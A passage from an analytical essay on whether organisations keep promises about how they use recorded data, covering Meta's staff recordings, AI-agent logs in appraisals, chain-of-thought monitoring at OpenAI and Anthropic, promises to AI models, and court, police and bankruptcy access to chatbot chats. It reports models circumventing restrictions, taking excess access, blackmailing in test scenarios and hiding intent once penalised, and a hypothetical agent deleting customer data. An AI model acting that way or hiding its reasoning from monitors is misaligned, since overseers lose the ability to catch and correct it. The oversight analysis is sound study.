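However, Meta's promise that managers had no access was untrue while the databases were open. It was also the more useful of the two promises, because an employee can rarely prove how a manager reached a decision. A manager who learned from a private conversation that someone was looking for another job could give that person a dull assignment and never mention the recording. In the earlier inequality, open access brings the chance of detection and punishment close to zero for any manager acting alone.

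Meta's statement that it had "no indication" is good evidence if its systems recorded everyone who opened the databases and investigators had gone through that list. Without such a record, the statement means only that no one had confessed or complained. It should be treated with caution because Meta was still investigating when it made it. The word "improperly" is also hard to apply when the system gave every employee permission to look.

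In Meta's favour, it stopped the recording within days of finding the problem, without an order from a regulator or court. An employee who was angry about the exposure also wrote that they saw no evidence of malicious access. The petition had led only to a pause button and some exemptions, so the security failure probably did more to stop the programme than the protest.

Making MCI optional would let staff stop supplying recordings if Meta broke its word, which would give them some of the power that pilots used to protect their flight data. But pilots bargained through a union and did not have to refuse individually. An employee who expects more layoffs may not want to be on a list of people who declined to help the company's AI.

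### What an agent's log shows about its user

The exposed MCI data included the prompts staff had typed into AI tools. An employer can collect such prompts without keystroke software, because the AI tools can keep their own records. An AI agent's log typically contains the user's instructions, the steps the agent took, its requests for permission and the user's answers. It may also include a count of tokens, the short pieces of text by which AI companies measure and bill usage.

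The instructions staff give an agent can be the most revealing part of a recording. People ask an agent things they would be embarrassed to ask a colleague, such as how a basic command works or what an acronym means. Someone reading a few months of prompts could see what an employee does not know, how clearly they think and which tasks they put off. Some prompts also concern private matters, since people use work computers for these too. One Meta employee wrote that they and thousands of others had opened personal tax and medical information on their work computers.

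Approvals show how closely a person supervises the agent. An engineer who approves a 40-line change after two seconds has almost certainly not read it. Corrections are harder to interpret. An employee who often overrules the agent may be an expert who notices its mistakes, or someone whose poor instructions cause them. Bosworth wanted Meta's agents to learn from these interventions, and the same record would show which employees intervened well.

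The main business products let employers see much of this. According to Microsoft's 2025 documentation, its 365 Copilot assistant stores prompts and responses, and authorised administrators can search them with Microsoft's compliance tools. The ordinary audit record shows who used Copilot, when, and which files it consulted, but not the text of the conversation. OpenAI gave companies with ChatGPT Enterprise a compliance interface for exporting their employees' conversations. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could send an employer usage figures for each user and a record of whether the user accepted or rejected the agent's actions. It left out the text of prompts unless an administrator chose to include it.

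Such defaults matter. FBI searches of Section 702 data fell sharply when employees had to opt in to searching it. But here the employer can change the setting. Line managers don't normally have an administrator's access, and the company can set up the vendor's software to keep them out. The software won't stop an administrator from giving a manager someone's conversations on request, though. Both work for the same employer, and the administrator may have no rule to cite in refusing.

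### AI use in rankings and appraisals

Companies began to include AI use in appraisals before they had good ways to measure it. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the online-shop company Shopify, told staff that questions about AI use would be added to performance and peer reviews. The questions relied on reports from employees and their colleagues, so no one had to open a log of AI use.

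In May 2026 Amazon ranked its developers on internal leaderboards by how many tokens they consumed. It wanted over 80% of them to use AI tools weekly. Developers raised their totals by running unnecessary AI tasks, and Amazon scrapped the scheme before the month was over, according to Human Resources Director's *Amazon's failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026). Amazon does not appear to have promised beforehand to keep token counts out of rankings, so this was a new use of the figures rather than a broken promise.

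The speed of the retreat is somewhat encouraging for workers. Ranking people by their token counts quickly made the counts useless, and Amazon presumably had to pay for the extra computing. But an employer can respond to gaming by monitoring work more closely. Caitlin Collins of Betterworks, which sells performance-management software, criticised measures that show whether employees use AI but not whether it improves their work. This is sensible management advice, but an employer who follows it has to examine what people did with the AI, which is far more intrusive than counting tokens.

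The cybersecurity company Mimecast has gone further in that direction. Its managers now consider AI in performance reviews, and they regularly receive reports written by AI agents on how much each employee uses AI and how efficiently that person spends tokens. Mimecast says it rewards the value people create, not how much they use AI or how much time they save (Stoller, 2026, *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*). That distinction may be hard to maintain, because a manager who has just read that one employee uses AI half as much as the others will probably remember it when writing the review. As at Amazon, no earlier promise seems to have prevented this use of the data.

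The question is more complicated at Meta, which had made a promise about similar data. The Information reported that Meta had officially tied employees' performance to their AI usage. This did not break the promise about MCI, which covered only what MCI recorded. But the apps that MCI monitored included Metamate, Meta's internal AI assistant. If Meta counts the use of Metamate in appraisals, a question that an employee asks it is recorded twice, once in the MCI database, which Meta promised not to use for appraisals, and once in the usage figures, which it does use. Few employees would distinguish between the two records when they heard Zuckerberg say that Meta used nothing for performance tracking.

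Employers have good reasons to look at usage figures. They pay for the tokens, and they need to know whether the spending helps and which teams need training. They can learn most of this from department totals, without naming anyone. To offer someone training, a company needs to know who is struggling, but it could show the individual figures to a trainer instead of the manager who decides on pay.

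### Investigating the agent and judging its user

Keeping the full logs out of appraisals is harder, because a company that uses agents has to investigate when one of them causes harm. Landymore described an incident in March 2026 in which an AI agent at Meta gave an employee advice it was not authorised to share, and sensitive data ended up exposed. Investigators of such an incident need to know what people asked the agent to do, what it was allowed to do, and whether anyone checked its advice before acting on it, all of which is also information about employees.

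Suppose an engineer asks an agent to free up space on a test server, and the agent deletes customer data. The company has one log of what happened. An investigator reads it to find out how to stop the agent from doing this again, and the engineer's manager reads it to decide whether to blame her.

| What the log contains | What the investigator learns | What the manager learns |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer wants the job done by five o'clock and tells the agent not to interrupt her with small questions | The agent had some reason to act alone | She was in a hurry and gave a vague instruction |
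| The agent asks to delete old backups, and she approves after two seconds | The request may have been too routine to get her attention | She probably did not read it |
| The agent notices that a folder contains customer data, reasons that she does not want to be interrupted, and deletes it | The agent stretched a preference about small questions into permission for a serious step | Her instruction contributed to the damage |
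| She notices 20 minutes later and stops the agent | The agent can do 20 minutes of damage before anyone reacts | She was not watching closely, though she did catch the problem |

The investigator needs the first entry, which records the engineer's instruction. If the company removed it to protect her, nobody could tell whether the agent had ignored an order to ask first or overinterpreted an order not to ask. The developer would have to correct the first fault by training the agent to follow instructions, and the second by giving it a rule that some steps require permission whatever the user has said.

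Removing her name would help only a little. Airlines can learn a lot from anonymous flight data because they look for patterns across thousands of flights. But an investigation of a single incident depends on its details, and those details usually identify the person. If six people work on the test server and only one had a deadline at five that day, the whole team will know who she is.

The manager's reading may also be unfair for a reason that a single log does not show. Suppose that 100 engineers each approve 200 requests a month, nearly all within a couple of seconds, and that one approval in 10,000 leads to serious damage. The company should then expect 100 × 200 ÷ 10,000 = 2 incidents a month. The two engineers involved acted the same way as the other 98. Disciplining them would punish bad luck, and the others would still approve requests in two seconds. It would probably help more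 to have the agent ask less often, and only about steps that are hard to undo.

To find this out, investigators have to look at everyone's approvals, including those of people who were never involved in an incident. They end up with a table showing how carefully each of the 100 engineers supervises their agent. The investigators need the table for only an afternoon, but it would be very useful to a manager preparing annual reviews. A thorough safety investigation can therefore produce more material for appraisals than a superficial one. Continuous monitoring, such as OpenAI's monitoring of the coding agents its own staff use, can also produce such material if the monitor reads what staff tell the agents.

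Using the logs for appraisals can make them less useful for safety. Amazon's developers ran pointless tasks once they knew the company was counting, and an investigator looking for unusual agent behaviour would have had to search through the extra activity. Meta's employees switched off recording when they distrusted it. An engineer who fears for her job might use a personal AI account that the company cannot monitor, or give the agent its riskiest instructions where the log will not capture them. She might also wait longer before clicking "approve" without reading any more carefully, which would make the approval times look better but leave them less useful to investigators.

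Employers still have a legitimate interest in what the logs show about staff. If an employee tells an agent to copy the customer database to a private account, the log may be the best evidence of theft, and a promise never to use it would protect the thief rather than colleagues and customers. A workable limit would need an exception for deliberate harm, like the FAA's. The company could also let investigators report what went wrong with the agent but withhold the user's name from managers unless someone outside the management line agreed that the exception applied.

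Such an exception would depend on what "deliberate" means, which the FAA's flight data rule also leaves undefined. The engineer in the example chose to tell the agent not to interrupt her, and she chose to approve the deletion of the backups, but she did not choose to delete any customer data. A manager who wanted to use the log against her could describe both decisions accurately and call the result deliberate.

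## Monitoring AI agents without training on what the monitor sees

The logs that show how an engineer supervised an AI agent also contain the agent's chain of thought. Developers read it to find out whether an agent is cheating on a task or ignoring a restriction. OpenAI and Anthropic both have a rule against rewarding or punishing a model during training for what it wrote there. Such training can teach a model to look good to the monitor instead of behaving well. Both companies later found they had broken the rule by accident.

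The rule protects the developer's own source of information, so the developer has a selfish reason to follow it. Few of the holders in the earlier cases had such a direct incentive.

### OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI reported on five months of monitoring the AI agents its staff use to write code inside the company. Another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking at the time, read what the agents saw and did, including their chains of thought, in 99.9% of internal coding traffic. People reviewed the more serious cases, usually within half an hour. Over tens of millions of sessions, the monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level.

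That is fewer than one session in 10,000, or about seven alerts a day, so a small team could read them all. OpenAI found that its agents were sometimes too eager to get around restrictions in order to finish a task, but saw no sign that they were pursuing aims of their own. The monitor also caught every problem that employees reported independently. This is a fairly weak test, because employees notice only some problems, and nobody reviews a session that neither they nor the monitor flagged.

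An agent's chain of thought can help a monitor interpret ambiguous actions. An agent that deletes a file may be tidying up or covering a mistake, and its reasoning may reveal which. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and answers.

### What the companies have promised

OpenAI's rule against supervising its models' reasoning dates from its first reasoning model, o1-preview. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explains that the company hid o1-preview's chain of thought from users mainly to avoid pressure to supervise it, and secondarily to stop rivals from training their own models on it. He writes that the company has since "strived to maintain the rule of not supervising the reasoning process".

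Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, says the company does not train against any monitoring of a model's chain of thought or internal activity, with two exceptions. One was an accident. The other was a filter that could read the reasoning in transcripts from earlier models, and Anthropic used some of those transcripts as training examples.

Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a rule of its own. Some of its researchers signed *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and other organisations. The paper recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect the ability to monitor reasoning, but it does not bind the authors' employers. OpenAI and Anthropic can change their own rules without anyone else's agreement.

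### The accidents

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt (called an episode), and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. To keep the rule, a developer has to keep the scorer from seeing the chain of thought, but this safeguard has failed at least four times.

| Models | Share of training affected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
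| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | Less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training | A technical error exposed the reasoning |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview | About 8% of episodes | A second error let scoring code see the reasoning |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% of episodes | Models that graded the attempts could read the reasoning |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | At least 2.7% of episodes | Reasoning leaked into the calculation of rewards |

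The last row comes from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, as summarised on the brokerage site Webull. Anthropic had also exposed the reasoning of an older model, Claude Opus 4, but apparently because it had not yet decided whether avoiding this was a priority, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research.

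Redwood suspects that many teams at Anthropic were building training tasks separately and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It thinks inspecting 100 random inputs to the scoring code would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance of seeing at least one in such a sample is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. Redwood estimates that noticing the problem would have taken a few hours, and that a process to prevent it would have taken a couple of weeks. Anthropic now aims to keep leaks below 0.1% of episodes. At 0.1%, 100 samples would reveal a leak only about 10% of the time, and an inspector would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

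OpenAI found its own error after building a system that automatically detects such exposure and running it on past training. When it then looked for damage, it found that scores hardly differed when the graders could not see the reasoning, and that a measure of how well monitors could read the model stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI gave Redwood Research an early draft of its findings, and Redwood's reviewer wrote in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had caused.

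The remaining concern is changes too rare for these tests to detect. If a model mentioned a dangerous aim in one episode in a thousand and the grader penalized it only in those episodes, the model might stop mentioning the aim while the overall measure stayed the same. The reviewer put the chance that something like this had happened at perhaps 3%. OpenAI had run experiments in which grading more samples did not change the reasoning much, but those experiments tested for other kinds of change.

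Anthropic does not know whether its 8% error affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers some effect plausible. Any damage may also carry over to later models, because both companies train new models partly on text written by older ones.

Nobody expected to gain from these accidents, so the earlier inequality does not apply to them. They resemble the FBI's unintended searches, which a new default reduced. AI companies could similarly build their training systems so that scoring code receives the chain of thought only if someone deliberately sends it.

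### From an alert to a new training task

Alerts can also influence training when no score depends on them. Suppose the monitor raises 100 alerts a week about agents wrongly deleting files. Engineers add training tasks that penalise such deletions, and the next version of the agent causes only 50 alerts. The new version may be wrongly deleting half as many files, or it may be deleting just as many and revealing less about it in its reasoning. If engineers try several versions and keep the one with the fewest alerts, they are selecting for few alerts, as direct training would.

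The indirect route is much weaker than direct training, however. Choosing the best of 16 versions passes on no more information from the monitor than four yes-or-no answers (2⁴ = 16), whereas direct training could use the monitor's verdicts on millions of episodes. Engineers also learn from reading the alerts, so more information gets through than the choice of version alone conveys, but a few people reading reports still exert far less pressure than an automatic score.

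Anthropic acknowledges that alerts influence its training in this way and tries to limit the effect. Its monitors and audits serve as a final test, which engineers may not train against or use to compare possible fixes. When a monitor finds a problem, engineers build a small separate test that reproduces it and try fixes on that test. The training data for the fix come from a third source. For subtle problems, Anthropic says it acts only once it understands the cause. Anthropic took several months to develop a fix for its models' tendency to blackmail people in certain test scenarios. It has deliberately not tried to fix their tendency to report wrongdoing to outsiders, because it has not done the analysis that a fix would need.

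Leaving a known problem alone is a real sacrifice and better evidence of commitment than a general statement. But the rule depends on Anthropic's own judgement of when it understands a problem's cause. After trying Mythos Preview internally, Anthropic added training tasks that penalised the model for taking more access than it had been given and for destructive workarounds. Anthropic considered this justified because earlier training had not covered such situations. That may well be right, but a hurried team could give the same reason for almost any addition.

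### Where to draw the line

Engineers need to be able to act on alerts, because a company that learned its agents were deleting customers' data would have to respond. A realistic rule would let them use an alert to find a cause but forbid them to choose between fixes by counting alerts from the same monitor. This works best when the cause lies outside the model. If a training task gives full marks to an agent that cheats, engineers can repair the scoring and confirm the repair without consulting the monitor. Where they have to penalise the behaviour itself, they can check the result with tests of what the agent does, and keep the monitor of its reasoning for a final check.

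Anthropic has also moved some monitoring closer to training. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company paused its riskier training tasks on unreleased models for several weeks and built an automatic classifier to monitor them, which it modified to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it. Whether this follows the rule depends on how the modification works, and a short promise not to train on monitored reasoning does not resolve that question.

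The meaning of "reasoning" is also becoming less clear. Pachocki explains that models now mix reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs, and that developers have to supervise many of these exchanges. If one agent writes a plan and passes it to another, the plan could count as a protected thought or as a message that the company may grade. A developer could therefore keep the wording of its rule unchanged while the rule protects less and less of what models write.

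Even a perfectly kept rule may not be enough. Redwood notes that training on a model's answers can also change its reasoning, and suspects this has affected Anthropic's models more than the accidents did. It therefore warns outsiders against focusing too much on whether companies train on the chain of thought.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose training the reasoning on purpose, but without a monitor. Their method rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's own output, whether that output is good or bad. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. If the method also works on the largest models, it could repair some of the damage from accidents, but it would make the rule harder to audit. An inspector can check fairly easily that scoring code never receives the reasoning.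 If some scoring code is allowed to receive it for a good purpose, the inspector has to work out what each score rewards.

### The case for training on alerts anyway

Some developers may decide that the rule has too many drawbacks. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) lists reasons to include a monitor in the reward. Experiments have shown that doing so can improve performance and reduce unwanted behaviour to some degree. Companies might also face legal pressure to ensure that no incriminating reasoning remains visible. A customer whose data an agent deleted will care more about preventing a repeat than about keeping the agent's reasoning readable.

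The improvement may be smaller than it looks, however. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that penalising "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and made the models hide their intent. A developer that trained this way would see fewer alerts because its monitor had become less reliable, and could easily mistake that for success. This problem is harder to notice than pilots losing trust in a reporting system, where a fall in reports shows the regulator that something is wrong.

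The earlier inequality can include this loss. Let *M* be the value of the monitoring that a developer gives up by training on it. Breach then pays when

*B* > *M* + *p* × *L*.

The developer loses *M* whether or not anyone catches the breach. In the earlier example, an expected penalty of 5 was too small to deter a breach worth 10. If *M* is 8, the total expected loss is 13 and the breach is no longer worthwhile. Deadlines can reverse this, because the benefit arrives before the next release and the monitoring may not be needed until a year later. If managers count *M* at half its value, the total falls to 9 and they go ahead. A team that has to finish a set of training tasks by Friday may hardly count *M* at all. Competition adds to the pressure, because a rival that trains on its monitor may have a model that appears better behaved.

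*M* also differs between companies. Pachocki calls monitoring the chain of thought OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work. Anthropic relies on it much less and says that reading a model's reasoning is not, in general, a reliable way to detect harmful intent. Anthropic's larger leaks are consistent with this difference, although the two companies may not have measured their leaks in the same way.

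The value of reading a model's chain of thought is probably falling for all developers. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026) examined how well models perform without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what they write. It concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. If the chain of thought becomes less informative, a developer loses less by training on it, and so has less self-interested reason to follow the rule against doing so with the models that most need monitoring.

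### What outsiders can verify

The Redwood article that criticised Anthropic also praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. GPT-5.4 Thinking was already in use at the time, and OpenAI later disclosed that it had graded some of that model's reasoning. If Redwood's specialists, who have contacts inside OpenAI, could not tell, an ordinary customer could not either. Almost everything the public knows about these breaches comes from the companies that committed them.

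Redwood's review of OpenAI's findings shows how much their credibility depends on trust in OpenAI. The conclusions looked reasonable to a reader who assumed the missing details would support them, somewhat weaker to one who relied only on the published evidence, and entirely unconvincing to one who assumed OpenAI had reported selectively. OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions to its post, but it keeps the scale of its training secret for commercial reasons. The scale matters because even a tiny share of an enormous training run may involve more training than nearly any published experiment.

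Hiding the chain of thought from users creates a similar difficulty. It removes one source of pressure to make the reasoning look presentable, but it also means outsiders can't check for themselves whether the reasoning has changed.

Reviewers bound to secrecy could see more. For its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic showed the redacted passages to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. For the August 2026 report, a trust that helps to govern Anthropic could have requested an external review but did not, as thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A code of practice turns reports on how well developers can monitor their models into filings to the EU's AI Office, according to Constantin (2026) in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. The regulator can question these filings, though the company still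 writes them. Pachocki wants third-party auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce safety standards for continued development.

An auditor could check the direct rule without learning much about how a company trains its models. Redwood suggests changing only the chain of thought in a random sample of episodes and checking whether the score changes. The company could publish the resulting number. The indirect route is harder to audit, because two identical training tasks may have different histories. The auditor would need a record of which alerts the engineers had read, what they changed afterwards and how they chose between versions. An audit log for alerts could supply much of this record.

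### Promises made to a model

Developers might also want to make promises to the models. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method for training models to report when they have broken instructions or taken a shortcut. If admitting a violation lowered a model's score, training would discourage admissions. The FAA dealt with the same problem by promising not to use pilots' reports to NASA against them. But pilots can read the regulation and ask colleagues whether the FAA keeps its word, and a model may have no similar way to check a developer's promise.

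In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden considers what a model could rely on when a developer makes it a promise. Developers control what a model sees and remembers, and they routinely test models in invented situations, so a model could reasonably suspect that the promise is another test. Finnveden would still like developers to be able to make believable offers, such as payment for evidence about a model's real aims or an assurance that they will not use certain information against it.

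Finnveden proposes that companies never deceive models about such deals, never lie to a model when a designated string of text is present, and compensate models for harm they suffer by helping. Compensation addresses a weakness in any promise of immunity. If a model revealed that it had dangerous aims, its developer would have to act on that, so the developer should not promise to ignore such a revelation. Singapore's ministers made that kind of promise about contact-tracing data. A developer could withdraw the model and still keep a promise to compensate it, if the model has interests that compensation can serve.

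The research organisation Forethought turned these ideas into a sample company policy, *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026). Only designated administrators could use the special markers, and the company would filter the markers out of everyone else's messages. It would log every use, and a compliance officer would review the log and publish a report each quarter. The policy encourages whistleblowing and forbids retaliation. It also requires the company to keep the models it has deployed and records of when it deceived them, so that it can compensate them later. A model would need these records as proof of what the company owed it, whereas people under surveillance are usually safer if records are deleted.

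These controls have the same weakness as the FBI's because the compliance officer works for the organisation that made the promise. Forethought also points out that no law protects an AI system from fraud, and its draft doesn't specify how the company could change the policy. A model could not use a union to withhold cooperation, and it might not remember the promise when the company broke it.

A model would have to judge the promise largely from its training data, which the developer selects. Forethought proposes including internal records of how the company applied the policy in that data, and never removing examples of violations. Years of public discussion would also be difficult to fake convincingly. A model trained on an accurate record would learn that Anthropic exposed reasoning to scoring code in 8% of one model's episodes, after an earlier, smaller error of the same kind. It could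 reasonably conclude that the company was sincere but might still fail to keep its promise.

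## AI chat records sought by courts, police and buyers

A company can lose control of users' conversations even if it means to keep its promises about them. In 2025, newspapers suing OpenAI obtained court orders that made it hand over 20 million conversations and keep chats it had promised to delete. A Canadian province is suing OpenAI for not warning the police about a user who later killed eight people. Character.AI, a bankrupt chatbot company, plans to transfer its users' chats to a new owner. A promise binds only the party that made it, and only as far as the law allows, so ministers' assurances could not stop Singapore's police from demanding contact-tracing data. Deleting records before anyone asks for them avoids the problem, but it helps less against a continuing court order, or when the company itself reads chats soon after people write them.

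### An order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times and other news organisations accuse OpenAI of infringing their copyright and say its models can reproduce articles word for word, so they wanted to see what ChatGPT had written for its users. OpenAI was deleting some of that evidence. Users could delete a chat or start a temporary one, and the company's policy was to keep temporary chats and text generated for paying software developers for 30 days (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*).

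In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, refused to make OpenAI keep all its chat logs. She asked whether it could set aside the chats that users wanted deleted, or anonymise them. OpenAI resisted, citing its users' wishes and numerous privacy laws. Months later it still had not told her whether it would set those chats aside without an order. On 13 May Wang (2025) therefore ordered it to "preserve and segregate" every output log it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

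The next day OpenAI (2025) asked Wang to reconsider, arguing that the order made it disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people and organisations. She declined. In June the company took its objection to the district judge, Sidney Stein. It argued in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (OpenAI, 2025) that it could no longer let users decide whether it kept their conversations. Wang had clarified the order's scope at a hearing, but OpenAI said the order remained largely in place.

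Stein upheld the order on 26 June. He thought it was a "permissible inference" that some people delete chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). He also suggested that OpenAI's user agreement already allowed the company to keep data for legal proceedings, according to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*.

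The inference about infringers is weak, because people also delete chats about their health or their marriage, and temporary chats expire whatever they contain. The newspapers' better argument was that the defendant controlled the deletion. If a promise to customers could excuse a company from keeping evidence, any company that expected a lawsuit could make such a promise. The point about the user agreement is legally sound, but the agreement's exception for lawsuits shows how little the promise covered, and few people who press "delete" know the exception exists.

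The order applied only to chats that still existed when Wang signed it. A temporary chat from 1 April had already expired and could not be recovered, but one from 20 April had a week left, so OpenAI had to keep it. The 30-day policy gave no protection to later chats while the order was in force, which shows that a court can suspend a company's promise to limit retention.

### Twenty million conversations

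The newspapers also wanted to read the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI kept in the ordinary course of business. OpenAI proposed a sample of 20 million anonymised conversations, then offered instead to hand over only those that involved the plaintiffs' works, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). On 7 November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample.

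She reasoned that OpenAI had not explained how disclosure would endanger users' privacy. The company would first remove identifying details, and a protective order already limited who could see evidence in the case and what they could do with it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025)). In December she refused to reconsider. Stein affirmed her orders on 5 January 2026, finding that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs (MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026)).

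OpenAI's narrower offer would have exposed far fewer people, but the newspapers would have had to trust OpenAI's search. They also needed to see conversations in which ChatGPT did not copy articles to work out how often it does. The larger sample exposes users who have nothing to do with the dispute. If OpenAI holds 20 billion logs and the sample is random, it contains one in every 1,000 conversations. A person with 500 stored conversations then has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of having at least one in the sample. Removing names helps most of these people, but as with Meta's recordings, the text itself can still identify some of them.

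The protective order is a use limit, and in one respect it is firmer than OpenAI's own promise, because the newspapers' lawyers cannot rewrite it and a judge who already knows the case can punish them for breaking it.

### Reporting users to the police

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it also monitors chats, and that it sends conversations to a small team of reviewers when it detects that a user is planning to harm someone else. The reviewers can ban the account, and the company may tell the police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Because OpenAI announced this policy, a referral under it doesn't break a promise, but many users probably never read the announcement.

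On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded several others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Investigators found that the shooter had made threats on ChatGPT, according to *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy* (Ali, 2026). The province and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California on 21 September. They allege that the company flagged the account in June 2025, almost eight months before the attack, and chose not to tell the police. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) notes that no court has tested these claims or applied a duty to warn to an AI company.

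Since 1976, California has required psychotherapists to take reasonable care to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens. A therapist knows the patient and can ask follow-up questions, whereas a reviewer at OpenAI sees a stranger's text, which may be a plan, a story or a joke.

The province's attorney general said that OpenAI had also refused to share the shooter's chat history with her government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Users might welcome such a refusal in other cases, but here it also withholds evidence of what the company knew. She has asked the federal government to change Canada's Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*).

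OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day. It gave no breakdown, so the figure does not show how many of the people referred were dangerous. It also announced that if a user's recent chats contained warning signs of violence, ChatGPT would be more cautious with information that could be misused (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026)). The company would then use the same signs to decide both what ChatGPT tells a user and whether to refer that user to the police.

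Supporters of wider referral can argue that the police often know things a chatbot company does not. An ambiguous threat looks different if officers have already visited the house or know that the family owns guns. If OpenAI waits until the chat alone proves an imminent attack, nobody may ever combine what the company knows with what the police know. After eight deaths, it is hard to defend withholding a serious warning from the police only because the user had not named a date.

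The opposing argument is that attackers are so rare that a looser rule for referring users to the police would add far more innocent people than attackers. Suppose that ten of 100 million users are planning an attack, and that software flags nine of them along with 10,000 harmless people. Strict reviewers might refer five attackers and 100 harmless people, while looser ones might refer all nine attackers and 1,000 harmless people. The looser rule finds four more attackers and sends the police 900 more innocent people, or 225 for each additional attacker. These numbers are invented, but any search for something very rare in a large population has this problem.

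Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends largely on what the police do next. If they quietly check their own records, they do little harm to an innocent person, but if they send armed officers to the home of someone in distress, the officers could kill that person. The police may also keep the chat and use it for something else, since OpenAI's rules do not bind them. And if people expect to be reported to the police whenever they mention violent thoughts, some will stop mentioning them, including a few whom a conversation might have calmed.

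The risk of lawsuits gives the company a reason to report more users to the police. If it doesn't report someone who goes on to kill, the victims' families and the government can sue it, whereas a harmless person it reports may never learn why the police called. A company that wanted only to avoid liability would therefore report too many people. Publishing how many of its reports turned out to be groundless would give it some reason to be careful.

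Early deletion does little to prevent referrals, because reviewers can act within days of a conversation. It mainly affects later investigators. If OpenAI had erased the flagged chats after 30 days, the province would have had no chat history to request in 2026. Deletion would have better protected the shooter's privacy, but it would also have shielded the company from scrutiny, since nobody could have checked what its reviewers had seen.

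### Selling the chats with the company

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, often for weeks or months, and stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). Some of the characters posed as therapists. When consumer groups tested one of these, it told the user that anything they shared would stay between the two of them and added "That's a promise" (Jones, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, 2026). The company made a narrower promise in its privacy policy: "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration".

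Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its business up for sale. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. The sale included more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The data included chats about self-harm and eating disorders, IP addresses, and the risk scores that the company had assigned to users it had flagged, according to Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*. A company that scores its users to protect them thus creates a list of its most vulnerable customers, which a later owner could use for other purposes.

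The winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was formed on 13 November, the day before Character.AI chose its $10 million offer as the opening bid. The judge made the company reveal who was behind the bid, and it named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). On 2 December Character.AI announced that the firm had won with a bid of over $32 million. The sale includes the brand, the apps, the AI models and the users' accounts and chat histories, but excludes the accounts of users under 18 and data associated with them. Disney is separately paying $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. The court will consider both deals on 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects to complete them at the end of the month (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales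 Auction* (2026)).

Character.AI says this is not a sale to a data buyer, because the new owner will run the service and users will keep their chats. The distinction is fair, since someone who has talked to the same character for a year may want to keep that history, which would be lost if the service closed. But the states object that nothing in the deal limits what the buyer may do with the data. They say the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honour deletion requests. The company has offered another promise, that the buyer is committed to high privacy standards.

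A bankrupt company also has little reason to hold out for better terms. The loss *L* in the earlier inequality shrinks, because a company selling its business will soon have no customers to lose. Its creditors want the highest price. The winning bid comes to about $1.50 for each American account, even with the brand, apps and models included. Many users would probably have paid more than that to keep their chats private, but they had no way to bid.

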